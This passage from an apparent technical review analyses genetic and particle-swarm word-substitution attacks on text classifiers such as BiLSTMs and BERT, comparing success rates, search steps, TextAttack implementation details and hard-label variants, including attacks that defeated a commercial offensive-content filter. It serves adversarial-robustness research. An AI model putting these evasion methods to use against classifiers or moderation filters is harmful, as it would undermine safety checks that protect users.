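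Reversing the sign would fix this. The particle in the example would then have a 70% chance of copying "horrific" from each best text it moved towards. Averaged over the cases where it moves towards one, both or neither, its chance of gaining the word in this round would rise from 33% to 59%.

The printed rule slows the swarm down but doesn't stop it. The new velocity is a weighted average of the old velocity and a number between −2 and 2, so it stays in that range and the chance of copying never falls below 0.12. The effect is also weaker for a new word like "portrayal", which only the swarm's best text contains. The particle's current word matches its own best text but not the swarm's, so the two effects cancel out and the chance of copying moves towards 0.5 as the old velocity fades. The rule does most harm when a particle has made a bad change, such as "ancient", and both best texts still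 have the original word, because the particle is then slow to change back.

TextAttack uses the opposite sign in its version of the search, counting a mismatch as 3 and a match as −3. A second reversal seems to undo this apparent correction. The library's movement routine copies words from a target text into a source text with a given probability. In code that a user quoted on GitHub, the source is the best text and the target is the particle. The new text therefore starts as the best text, and wherever the two differ, the routine is likely to put the particle's own word back in. The user asked whether the two texts were in the right order.

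If the rest of the update follows the published formula, the larger numbers make the problem worse. In the worked example, the chance of copying "horrific" during a move would fall from 0.36 to about 0.10. If the swarm's members rarely copy from the best texts, the attack is close to 60 separate searches by mutation, so experiments with this code may provide little evidence about particle swarms themselves. The library's numbers match an earlier setting by Zang and colleagues, who first allowed velocities of up to 3 and later reduced the limit to 1.

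The order of the two texts also matters when a move would break a constraint. After 21 failed attempts, the routine returns the source text, which a comment in the code describes as not moving. But if the source is the best text, the particle jumps straight to it. TextAttack's standard recipe for this attack restricts only which words may change, so this problem should mainly affect users who add a constraint on the whole text, such as a minimum similarity to the original.

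To mutate a text, TextAttack's swarm tests every available substitute at every position and keeps the best one for each. It then draws a position with a probability proportional to the gain in score. The 2018 attack tries only a few substitutes at one random position. With ten eligible words and eleven substitutes for each, one swarm mutation takes 110 queries. In an August 2026 test of the swarm with WordNet synonyms, TextAttack recorded an average of about 47,000 queries per news item.

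The TextAttack recipe also counts any wrong class as a success and sets no limit on the share of changed words. Both choices make it easier for the attack to succeed than in the original experiments.

### Success rates

Zang and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM and the base version of BERT, using random samples of 1,000 correctly classified texts. They discarded any adversarial text with more than 25% of its words changed. The full attack, with sememes and the particle swarm, had these results:

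| | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the BiLSTM | 100% | 93.8% | 73.4% |
| Success rate against BERT | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Words changed, BiLSTM | 3.7% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Words changed, BERT | 3.7% | 8.2% | 11.7% |

The attack fooled the BiLSTM on every sampled IMDB review. It failed against BERT on only 13 in 1,000, although BERT is a much larger model and was trained on far more text. On SNLI, BERT was easier to fool than the BiLSTM.

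The modification rates amount to only a few words per text. A rate of 3.7% is fewer than four words in a 100-word review, and 9% is one or two words in a 17-word SST-2 sentence. In a ten-word SNLI hypothesis, 11.7% is just over one word, so most of the successful SNLI attacks probably changed a single word. This makes SNLI a weak test of the search method, as it was for the genetic attack.

Zang and colleagues compared their attack directly with the genetic attack by testing every combination of three sources of substitute words and three search methods on the same models.

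### Better substitutes or a better search?

Shuhuai Ren and colleagues published the greedy method used in these tests in 2019. It ranks the words of the original text once, by their importance to the victim model and the effect of their best substitute, and then replaces them in that order. It is weaker than the greedy search that retests every position after each change. All figures are success rates in per cent.

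| Substitutes | Search | BiLSTM: IMDB | BiLSTM: SST-2 | BiLSTM: SNLI | BERT: IMDB | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Embedding | Greedy | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| Embedding | Swarm | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
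| WordNet | Greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| WordNet | Swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| Sememes | Genetic | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| Sememes | Greedy | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| Sememes | Swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

The rows for the embedding with the swarm and for sememes with the genetic algorithm are identical in all six columns. Two different attacks would almost never produce the same six figures by chance. The paper's appendix gives them different modification rates, so they did produce different texts. Against the BiLSTM on IMDB, for example, the first changed 7.0% of the words and the second 5.3%. One row is therefore probably a copying error.

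The row for sememes with the genetic algorithm is more likely to be the mistaken one. If it were correct, sememes would do worse than WordNet synonyms in three of the six tests with genetic search, although they do better in all twelve tests with the other two methods. It would also contradict Zang and colleagues' statement that sememes consistently did better than the alternatives. The same figures cause no such conflict as results for the embedding with the swarm. The 2019 draft also suggests that the sememe row is wrong, because in its tests of genetic search on English texts, sememes did better than WordNet synonyms in three of four and tied in the other.

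The doubtful row makes the swarm look much better than the genetic algorithm. With sememes, the swarm appears to gain 22.5 percentage points on SNLI against the BiLSTM and 25.8 against BERT, but both figures are too doubtful to rely on.

With WordNet synonyms, where the results show no sign of error, the swarm beats the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 10.4 points. The smallest gain, on SST-2 against BERT, could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000, but the others are too large for that. If the embedding row is correct, the swarm also beats the genetic algorithm there, by 6.1 to 10.8 points.

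The swarm is probably the better search under these conditions, but the conditions somewhat favoured it. Zang and colleagues tuned its settings on validation data and used the recommended settings for the other methods. They gave the swarm and the genetic algorithm the same population size and number of rounds, but the number of queries may still have differed. If their swarm used the thorough mutation found in TextAttack, some of its advantage may have come from that rather than from the way particles move. It would have been fairer to compare the swarm with a genetic algorithm that used the same mutation step.

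The swarm also beat the greedy method in every test with WordNet synonyms or sememes, by an average of 5.9 points against the BiLSTM and 16.1 against BERT. The gap may be larger for BERT because substitutions interact more strongly in it, which would hurt a method that fixes the order of its substitutions in advance. A greedy search that updated its choices after every change might have narrowed the gap.

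The genetic algorithm beat the greedy method in every test on BERT, with either the embedding or WordNet synonyms. On the BiLSTM, it did better only on IMDB and worse on the shorter texts of SST-2 and SNLI. Searching with a population seems to help most when the text is long or the victim model is BERT.

Changing the substitute words had a larger effect than changing from the genetic algorithm to the swarm, at least on short texts. On SST-2 and SNLI, switching from WordNet synonyms to sememe-based substitutes raised the success rate by 10.3 to 16.3 percentage points with the swarm and by 10.2 to 14.4 points with the greedy method. On IMDB, the switch raised the swarm's success rate by at most 2.5 points, because it was already above 96%.

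Much of this gain may come from having more substitutes, which raises the success rate whether or not the extra words are good ones. Zang and colleagues also loosened the limits of the original genetic attack, raising the number of neighbours considered from 8 to 20, the distance limit from 0.5 to 1, and the number of candidates kept by the language model from 4 to 10. With the same search, the success rate on SST-2 rose from 67.7% to 90.3% against the BiLSTM and from 66.2% to 83.5% against BERT. Human judges found that the new substitutes also changed the meaning more often.

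## What have later attacks changed in the search?

Most later attacks keep the overall structure of the genetic algorithm or particle swarm and change specific steps. They often change the list of substitute words too, which makes it hard to tell how much the new search contributed.

### Which swaps are allowed

The 2018 genetic attack draws candidates from the neighbours of the word currently in the text. If "film" has become "movie", the next candidates are neighbours of "movie", so a word can change several times and drift away from its original meaning. The language model also scores each candidate against the current text, so changing one word can allow or forbid a change to another, and the search space has no clear boundary. This made it difficult for Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, to prove that a model answers correctly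 on every text an attacker could reach.

Jia and colleagues therefore fixed the list of substitutes for each position in advance, using only the original text, and allowed each word to change once. The list starts with the word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a distance limit. A candidate stays on it only if

log P(passage with the substitute) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5,

where the passage is the word and up to six words on either side. With natural logarithms, a substitute can make the passage up to e⁵, or about 148, times less probable. The slower language model in the 2018 attack could look at only one word on each side.

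They also measured how far drift can go by grouping each word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A series of small steps can therefore lead from "good" to "bad", even though counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart.

The fixed lists also help genetic search. Jia and colleagues set no limit on the number of changed words, so every combination of listed substitutes is allowed, and crossover between two allowed texts always produces another. The search space has a median of 10³¹ texts per IMDB review, but it is well defined, which made it possible to calculate certified accuracy.

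The language model checks each substitute with the surrounding words unchanged, so it can miss substitutes that don't work together. In one adversarial review, "creepy guy" became "terrifying buddy". The model had checked "terrifying guy" and "creepy buddy", but not "terrifying buddy".

Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level*, instead let their Improved Genetic Algorithm (IGA) change the word at one position up to five times, each time choosing from the neighbours of the current word. They argued that a single replacement from a short list can leave the search stuck, while repeated replacement can reach synonyms that the first list left out. IGA can also restore the original word, while the 2018 attack has no mutation step that does this.

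Wang and colleagues intended the limit of five substitutions per word to keep the final word a synonym of the original, but it can't guarantee that. TextAttack's version measures distance from the current word rather than from the original. Five steps of 0.5 could cover a distance of 2.5, and two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the two limits together don't exclude any word. Drift from the original meaning is less likely in long texts, because mutation picks positions at random. Twenty mutations of a 100-word review would change about two words twice and seldom change any word three times. In a nine-word sentence, repeated changes would be common.

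### The first population and crossover

The 2018 attack can fill its first population with duplicates when the text is short. IGA avoids this by making one starting text for each word position, replacing the word there with the best available substitute. The population size then depends on the length of the text, so a nine-word sentence gets nine members and a 200-word review gets 200. TextAttack instead fixes the population size at 60.

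Wang and colleagues also replaced word-by-word crossover with Holland's one-point version. If only one parent has a certain pair of substitutions, d positions apart in a text of n words, the child now inherits both with a probability of

½(1 − d/n).

In a 100-word review, one-point crossover has a 49.5% chance of preserving a pair of adjacent words, compared with 25% for word-by-word crossover. For words 90 positions apart, its chance falls to 5%. One-point crossover is therefore better at preserving pairs that are less than half the text apart. This should suit a CNN, whose filters read short runs of neighbouring words, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of crossover separately.

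They compared the full IGA with the 2018 attack on three datasets, including Yahoo! Answers, which contains questions on ten topics. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | After 2018 attack | After IGA | Words changed, 2018 attack | Words changed, IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
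| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| AG News, CNN | 91.7 | 24.1 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| AG News, BiLSTM | 91.9 | 37.4 | 32.7 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 68.4 | 13.7 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | 71.6 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 72.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 3.6 |

IGA lowered accuracy further in all nine tests and changed fewer words in seven. Each test used only 200 texts, so chance could explain many of the individual gaps, but probably not the overall pattern. IGA was also faster, taking 6 to 10 minutes per text compared with 35 to 45.

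It is unclear which change accounts for IGA's improvement. Wang and colleagues altered the first population, crossover and mutation together. They also dropped the language model, which they considered slow, and unnecessary because synonyms mostly preserve syntax. Removing it saves time but also enlarges the search space, which by itself makes success more likely. In one film review, IGA changed "a provoking storyline, a warm and enjoyable experience" to "a causing storyline, a lukewarm and enjoyable experience". A language model might have rejected "causing".

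Volunteers correctly classified the sentiment of about 89% of the texts from each attack, compared with 93.7% of unaltered reviews, so the looser rules did not make the sentiment harder for people to recognise.

### When crossover breaks the constraints

Crossover is safe in the search space that Jia and colleagues defined because the word chosen at one position never affects which words are allowed at another. Most attacks also have constraints that depend on the whole text, so two acceptable parents can produce an unacceptable child.

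The simplest case is a limit on the number of changed words. Suppose the attacker may change four words, and two parents have four changes each, all in different positions. The child inherits each of the eight changes with a probability of one half. It has four changes on average, but 36% of the time it has five or more and breaks the limit. A child can also fall below a minimum similarity to the original sentence if each parent is just similar enough and the child combines their changes.

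The original genetic and swarm attacks ignored this problem, which Yoo and colleagues repaired with up to 20 retries.

The repair makes the search depend more on mutation. In the example, rejecting every child with more than four changes lowers the average number of changes from 4 to about 3.1, and mutation has to make up the difference. If every retry fails, the child is a copy of one parent, which happens more often when the constraints are strict. If only one child in 20 is acceptable, about a third of crossovers end this way.

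TextAttack's recipes for IGA and the 2018 attack turn the check off, so crossover can exceed the 20% limit on changed words.

### Adding similarity to the fitness

The 2018 attack and the sememe-based swarm rank texts only by the probability of the wrong class. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, gave each text three scores instead:

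- the absolute change in the victim model's output;
- the overlap with the original, counting only words in the same position;
- the similarity of the two texts' vectors, as computed by InferSent, a network that turns sentences into vectors.

The second score is the modification rate in another form. If c of n words have changed, the overlap is (n − c)/(n + c). Changing two words in a four-word sentence gives an overlap of 2/6, or one third.

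Mathai and colleagues compared texts on each of the three scores separately instead of combining them into one number. A text beats another if it is at least as good on all three. If neither wins, the algorithm prefers the one that is less like the rest of the population. NSGA-2, a standard method for problems with several goals, then selects 64 texts from the parents and children, favouring those that no other text beats. A separate formula, which also rewards fluency, picks the final adversarial text.

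This arrangement can keep useless texts in the population. The original text has perfect overlap and similarity scores, so no altered text can beat it on all three scores, and a text with one ineffective change is almost as hard to beat. The first score also ignores the direction of the change, so a substitution that makes the victim model more confident in the correct class can count as progress.

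With word substitutions alone, the best version of the attack succeeded on average on 50% of SST-2 sentences and 27% of IMDB reviews across three LSTM-based models. Other population attacks usually do better on long reviews than on short sentences. Two of this attack's three scores favor texts that stay close to the original, which may hinder the search when a long review needs many changes.

The choice of mutation also affected the results. These results came from mutations generated by a network trained to reproduce a sentence, whose less likely outputs differ from the original by a word or two. Substitutes from word vectors gave averages of 39% and 22%. Allowing typing errors as well as substitutions raised the best results to 66% and 36%.

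Mathai and colleagues compared their attack only with DeepWordBug, which changes the spelling of words, so their experiments don't show whether three scores work better than one. In their study of 34 people, 94% gave the original and altered texts the same label, and 85% thought they had the same meaning.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a 2021 genetic attack by Shijun Ye and colleagues whose single fitness score also included similarity to the original text. The attack removed each word in turn to find the most influential ones, then replaced all of them from the start of the search.

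Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, used a measure of closeness designed for Chinese. They replaced words with others that a reader might connect to them through a chain of associations, rather than with synonyms. For example, the Chinese word *yòuzhì* means "naive", and the English word "naive" sounds a little like *ná yīfú* ("take clothes"), so that phrase can replace *yòuzhì* after two steps. Other steps use abbreviations, characters that look alike, or characters split into their parts.

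Their particle swarm ranks a text by

score = (1 − C)/L,

where C is the victim model's confidence in the correct class and L is the total number of association steps in the text. Dividing by L favours texts that readers can decode easily, but it is a severe penalty. Going from one step to two must double 1 − C just to keep the score the same.

This can make the search rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose one substitution lowers the model's confidence in the correct class to 0.6, for a score of 0.40. A two-step version lowers it to 0.3 and fools a two-class model, but scores only 0.35. According to the published description, the search runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the text with the best score, so it would return the first text, which doesn't fool the model. Keeping successful and unsuccessful texts separate, and using L only to rank the successful ones, would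 avoid this.

### Choosing the parents

Later attacks choose parents in two ways that differ from the 2018 attack's proportional rule and TextAttack's softmax. IGA draws parents at random, so the fittest text's only advantage is that it passes unchanged into the next generation. Mathai and colleagues use tournaments, in which the fitter of two texts becomes a parent.

The table compares these rules for a population of three texts. The tournament draws two different texts and compares them on a single score.

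| Rule | Chances with fitness 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 | Chances with fitness 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.3 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.334, 0.333, 0.332 |
| Random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Tournament of two | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

Softmax is the only selection rule here that depends on the absolute size of the scores. When two texts have nearly equal fitness F and differ by Δ, proportional selection makes the better one about 1 + Δ/F times as likely to be chosen as the other, while softmax makes it about 1 + Δ/0.3 times as likely. Softmax therefore favours the better text less strongly than proportional selection does when fitness is below 0.3, and more strongly when it is above 0.3.

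Favoring fitter parents more strongly isn't always better, because it can quickly fill the population with near-copies of one text. IGA did well with random parents, perhaps because its mutation already picks the best substitute at each chosen position. Wang, Mathai, Singh and their colleagues didn't compare selection rules while keeping the rest of the attack the same, so their results don't show which rule works best.

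### Moving the swarm

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, made three changes to the particle swarm of Zang and colleagues.

The first change is to the starting velocities. LEAP draws one number from an ordinary random range and another from a Lévy distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few very large ones, and keeps the larger of the two. Xiao and colleagues expected the occasional long jumps to spread the swarm more widely. That reasoning suits particles moving through physical space, but in a text, velocity controls how readily a particle copies words from the best texts rather than how far it moves. A very large value should, if anything, pull the particles together.

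LEAP also sets each particle's inertia weight according to its fitness, instead of lowering the weight steadily for the whole swarm. The weakest particle gets the minimum weight of 0.2, so it responds most to the latest comparison with the best texts. Particles with above-average fitness get a random weight.

The third change is a greedy mutation, which tests replacements throughout the text and keeps the best one. LEAP also mutates heavily altered texts more often than the earlier attack did. A particle with half its words changed has a 50% chance of mutating, up from zero.

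Xiao and colleagues tested BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and an LSTM on IMDB, AG News and lines of poetry. LEAP's average success rate was 79.1%, compared with 73.0% for the sememe-based swarm. They also added the three changes one at a time in tests on BERT:

| Version | IMDB success | IMDB time | AG News success | AG News time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sememe-based swarm | 91.3% | 58.5 s | 69.6% | 177.8 s |
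| With Lévy starting velocities | 91.6% | 44.0 s | 71.2% | 123.0 s |
| With adaptive inertia as well | 91.6% | 34.8 s | 77.8% | 99.7 s |
| Full LEAP | 92.2% | 29.4 s | 81.2% | 70.2 s |

The improvement on AG News is too large to be chance in samples of 1,000 texts. On IMDB the success rate barely changed, but the time per successful text halved. The share of words replaced also fell, from 17.3% to 11.3% on IMDB and from 24.4% to 15.7% on AG News.

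The first step in the table is the hardest to interpret, because LEAP takes its substitutes from WordNet while the earlier swarm attack uses HowNet. Zang and colleagues had found three to four times as many substitutes per word in HowNet as in WordNet, so the fall in time from 58.5 to 44.0 seconds may come from having fewer words to try. Xiao and colleagues, however, rejected HowNet partly because they thought it gave too small a search space. The later steps are better evidence for the new search, since they appear to keep the substitutes the same.

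The comparison also depends on how well the original swarm worked. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments in TextAttack, whose swarm code seems to mix up the particle with the text it is moving towards. If their baseline had this fault, part of LEAP's advantage could come from repairing or avoiding it. LEAP's published velocity formula keeps the doubtful sign from Zang and colleagues.

Huang and Chen's velocity formula has the opposite sign. A mismatch with the particle's own best text or the swarm's best text raises the velocity and a match lowers it, so a particle changes most readily where it differs from both. When a particle changes a word, it either copies the swarm's best text at that position or takes one random step along the chain of associations. Copying becomes more common in later rounds. The particle's own best text affects the velocity, but the particle never copies words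 from it.

Huang and Chen's attack cut BERT's accuracy on Chinese takeaway reviews from 93.4% to 32.8%, while the better of two earlier attacks cut it to 52.8%. The new attack also cut the accuracy of Baidu's commercial text filter on offensive messages from 96.4% to 25.2%. But the earlier attacks used different substitutes and didn't search with a swarm, so the results don't show whether the corrected sign helped. The altered texts were also harder to read. When three people tried to restore the originals, their versions differed more from the originals than with either earlier attack.

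### GAversary and the effect of a looser search space

In 2026, Singh and colleagues published GAversary, a genetic attack with few restrictions on its substitutes. It stores each member of the population as a list of changes, such as "position 2, apples", rather than as a full text. Crossover copies each change from either parent with probability one half. Mutation picks any word except common function words, tests several substitutes and keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest in the desired direction. It can also revise a word that has already changed.

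GAversary differs from the 2018 attack mainly in how it finds substitutes. The 2018 attack looks for neighbours of the original word. According to Singh and colleagues, GAversary hides that word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on each side, and looks for words near that vector. They don't explain how they calculate the vector. This method should produce words that fit the sentence, but they may not be synonyms of the original. For example, "good" and "terrible" both fit the gap in "The film was really ___".

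GAversary's published examples look different from this description. In one review, "some of the figures from the real-life story" became "some of the numerals from the real-life story". "Numerals" is a neighbour of "figures" in another sense and fits the context badly, which is the kind of mistake a search around the original word would produce. GAversary also changed "the" to "per" in several texts, although its rules exclude words like "the".

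GAversary has no part-of-speech rule and no minimum similarity between the old and new texts. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and A2T, which uses the victim model's gradient to choose which words to replace with counter-fitted neighbours. The table gives the victim models' accuracy in per cent, with GAversary's average number of queries in the last column.

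| Dataset and model | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary | GAversary's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, CNN | 76.8 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 92 |
| MR, LSTM | 77.9 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 7.0 | 89 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 36.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 | 133 |
| AG News, CNN | 91.6 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 56.9 | 204 |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.6 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 205 |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.2 | 218 |

GAversary was the most effective attack in every test, but its margin varied widely. Against the CNN on MR, it caused errors on about 92% of the texts that the model had originally classified correctly, compared with 64% for BAE. Against BERT on AG News, the figures were 23% and 14%.

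It also changed about 21% of the words on MR, compared with 11% to 14% for the other attacks, and about 13% on AG News, compared with 7% to 9%. Its texts were slightly less similar to the originals by an automatic measure, scoring 0.83 to 0.84 on MR, compared with 0.85 to 0.88. It used roughly twice as many queries as BAE and six to nine times as many as A2T.

GAversary's higher success rate can't be credited to its genetic search alone, because its search space is less constrained than those of its rivals. A greedy search with the same substitutes and no further constraints might have done just as well, but Singh and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

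The number of changed words is another reason to doubt that selection and crossover contribute much to GAversary's successes. The attack mutates every member of its first population five times. If an MR sentence has ten eligible words, five random mutations would change about four different ones. The successful texts have 21% of their words changed on MR, or about four words in an average 20-word sentence, and 13% on AG News, or between five and six words in an average 43-word item. They therefore have about as many changes as the first population, or slightly more. Many of them probably came from that population or the next few generations, after little or no selection and crossover.

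Singh and colleagues also report their settings inconsistently. In the text, the population is 60 and the results stopped improving after 20 generations, while in the table of settings, the population is 20 and the maximum is 30 generations.

Neither version fits the query counts easily. Even with 20 members, building the first population takes 100 mutations, and each one tests several substitutes. An average of 89 queries is possible only if many attacks succeed before the first population is complete, or if the count leaves out repeated texts. The counts are even harder to explain when attacks fail, because scoring 20 children for 20 generations takes 400 queries. Most attacks on BERT with AG News failed, yet they averaged 218 queries. That average may cover only successful attacks, in which case it understates the number of queries needed to attack a typical text.

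## How does a genetic attack work with labels alone?

The fitness used by the 2018 genetic attack and the sememe-based swarm fails if the victim model returns only a class, because every text the model still classifies correctly then scores zero. The 2018 attack couldn't choose parents, because it divides each fitness by the total, which would also be zero.

Nearly all small changes to a text leave its label unchanged, so queries close to the original reveal little. A query yields about 0.08 bits of information on average if one altered text in a hundred changes the label, and one bit if half of them do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that an attacker learns more by starting from a text that already fools the model, because swapping a few of its words often restores the correct label.

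Rishabh Maheshwary, Saket Maheshwary and Vikram Pudi had already reversed the search in this way in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. They start with a text that fools the model and bring it as close as they can to the original x. Their problem is:

maximise Sim(x, x′), where the victim model gives x′ a different class from x.

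Sim is the similarity of the two texts, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector. The attacker can compute it without querying the victim model. The wrong label was the goal of the 2018 attack but is a constraint here, and the attacker needs only the victim model's predicted label to check whether a text meets it.

### Random swaps and restored words

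The attacker first lists the 50 nearest neighbours of each word in a counter-fitted embedding, leaving out those with a different part of speech. The attacker doesn't change common function words. The attacker then picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the classifier outputs any wrong label.

The 30% limit may not hold in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *HQA-Attack* that they used the same random start and that it changed between 31% and 43% of the words on five datasets.

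Many of these swaps are unnecessary, so the attacker next restores original words in two passes. In the first, the attacker restores each word on its own and checks whether the model still misclassifies the text. In the second, the attacker restores the words that passed this check, starting with the one that most increases the text's similarity to the original, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.

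In an invented example, a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is dull, the jokes are old, and the lead gives a terrible performance" negative. The attacker randomly swaps "dull" for "drab", "old" for "ancient" and "terrible" for "dreadful", and the third swap changes the label to positive. Restoring "old" or "dull" alone keeps the label positive, but restoring "terrible" makes it negative again. The attacker restores "old" first. Restoring "dull" as well would make the label negative, so the attacker keeps "drab" and "dreadful".

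The second pass ends at the first failure, even if the attacker could have safely restored a word further down the list. It also never updates the order of the list, which the attacker worked out before restoring any words. The genetic step can correct some of these mistakes.

### The genetic step

Mutation works on one changed position. It first tries the original word and keeps it if the text still fools the model. Otherwise, it tests every synonym of the original word and, among those that keep the wrong label, chooses the one that makes the text most similar to the original. If none is at least as good as the current word, the current word stays. Using synonyms of the original word rather than the current one prevents the meaning from drifting over repeated mutations.

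The attack builds the first population by mutating each word that is still changed, which gives one text per word. In the example, the population has two texts. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, and about 21% of their words are still changed at this point, so the first population usually has only one or two texts, although the nominal size is 30.

Each generation then has four steps:

1. The most similar text passes unchanged into the next generation.
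2. The algorithm draws two parents, with probabilities that depend on their similarity to the original.
3. It crosses this pair 29 times, taking each word at random from either parent, and discards children that the victim model classifies correctly. It apparently also discards those that are less similar to the original than the best text.
4. It mutates each remaining child at one random position, unless the original word is already back there.

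The search runs for at most 100 generations and mutates each position at most 25 times.

The attack selects parents using a softmax over the similarities, with a temperature of 1. For three texts with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the chances are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so each text is almost equally likely to be chosen. Proportional selection would give nearly the same chances of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. For similarities between 0 and 1, the softmax makes the best text at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to become a parent as the worst.

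All 29 children in a generation come from the same pair, chosen in one such draw. A useful change in any other text is lost unless that text is the best one or a later mutation makes the same change again.

Mutating one child can also take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for the synonyms, so mutating 29 children can take almost 1,500. As described, the attacker checks the labels first and compares similarities afterwards. Sorting the synonyms by similarity and testing them from the top until one works would give the same result with fewer queries.

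### What each step contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues report success rates against BERT of 98.9% on IMDB and 94.8% on SNLI. These figures are 100% minus BERT's accuracy after the attack, so they include texts that BERT misclassified before the attack. Excluding those texts lowers the rates to about 98.8% and 94.2%.

They also ran the attack on BERT after removing some of the attack's steps. The table shows the share of words changed, with the similarity to the original text in brackets.

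| Steps used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps only | 20.1% (0.60) | 24.3% (0.57) | 34.6% (0.22) |
| Swaps, then restored words | 6.0% (0.80) | 9.7% (0.74) | 21.0% (0.26) |
| Swaps, then genetic step | 4.2% (0.81) | 7.2% (0.74) | 18.0% (0.37) |
| All three | 3.1% (0.89) | 6.7% (0.80) | 16.7% (0.45) |

On IMDB, restoring original words lowers the share of changed words by 14.1 percentage points and needs at most two queries per changed word. The genetic step then roughly halves the number of words still changed, bringing the total reduction to 17.0 points. In an average review of 215 words, the number of changed words falls from about 43 to 13 after restoration, then to 7 after the genetic step.

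The genetic step clearly helps, but the table doesn't show that keeping a population of texts contributes to the improvement. The step's mutation also restores original words and looks for better synonyms, so repeatedly mutating a single text might have achieved much of the same improvement. Maheshwary and colleagues didn't test this.

The high success rates also aren't much evidence about the genetic algorithm, because it starts only after a text already fools the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that all attacks with the same random start leave the victim model with the same accuracy. The later steps affect success only if the attacker also sets a limit, such as a maximum share of changed words. The 98.9% figure therefore mainly measures how often random synonym swaps can fool BERT.

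### Does it beat attacks that see scores?

Maheshwary and colleagues claim a higher success rate than earlier attacks, with fewer changed words, despite the harder setting. These are their main comparisons with population attacks, with the share of changed words in brackets:

| Dataset and model | 2018 genetic attack | Sememe-based swarm | Hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 97.0% (14.7%) | 100% (3.7%) | 99.8% (2.9%) |
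| IMDB, BERT | – | 98.7% (3.7%) | 98.9% (3.1%) |
| SNLI, InferSent | 70.0% (23.0%) | 73.4% (11.7%) | 96.6% (17.7%) |
| SNLI, BERT | – | 78.9% (11.7%) | 94.8% (16.7%) |

The figures for the two score-based attacks match those that Alzantot and colleagues and Zang and colleagues published, so they probably come from those papers rather than from new runs. This makes the comparison unfair. The hard-label attack could choose from up to 50 substitutes per word, while Alzantot's 2018 attack had at most four and Zang's swarm attack had an average of 11 to 14. The 70% listed under InferSent comes from a different model, the simpler SNLI network that Alzantot and colleagues attacked.

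Another difference on SNLI is that both score-based attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, while the hard-label attack could stop at neutral, as it does in both entailment examples that Maheshwary and colleagues give. This could explain much of the hard-label attack's lead on SNLI, where it also changed more words than the particle-swarm attack.

On IMDB, the two attacks succeed almost equally often. The genetic attack's lower share of changed words may be misleading, because 3.1% of an average full-length review is about seven words, while the swarm's 3.7% is fewer than four words in the shorter reviews that Zang and colleagues used.

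The comparison with TextFooler covers 24 combinations of dataset and model. TextFooler is a greedy attack that uses scores to decide which words to replace first. The hard-label attack changed fewer words than TextFooler in 23 of the combinations. It left the victim model with lower accuracy in 18, the same in two and higher in four. Those last six results contradict the paper's statement that accuracy after the attack fell by at least 32% more in every case.

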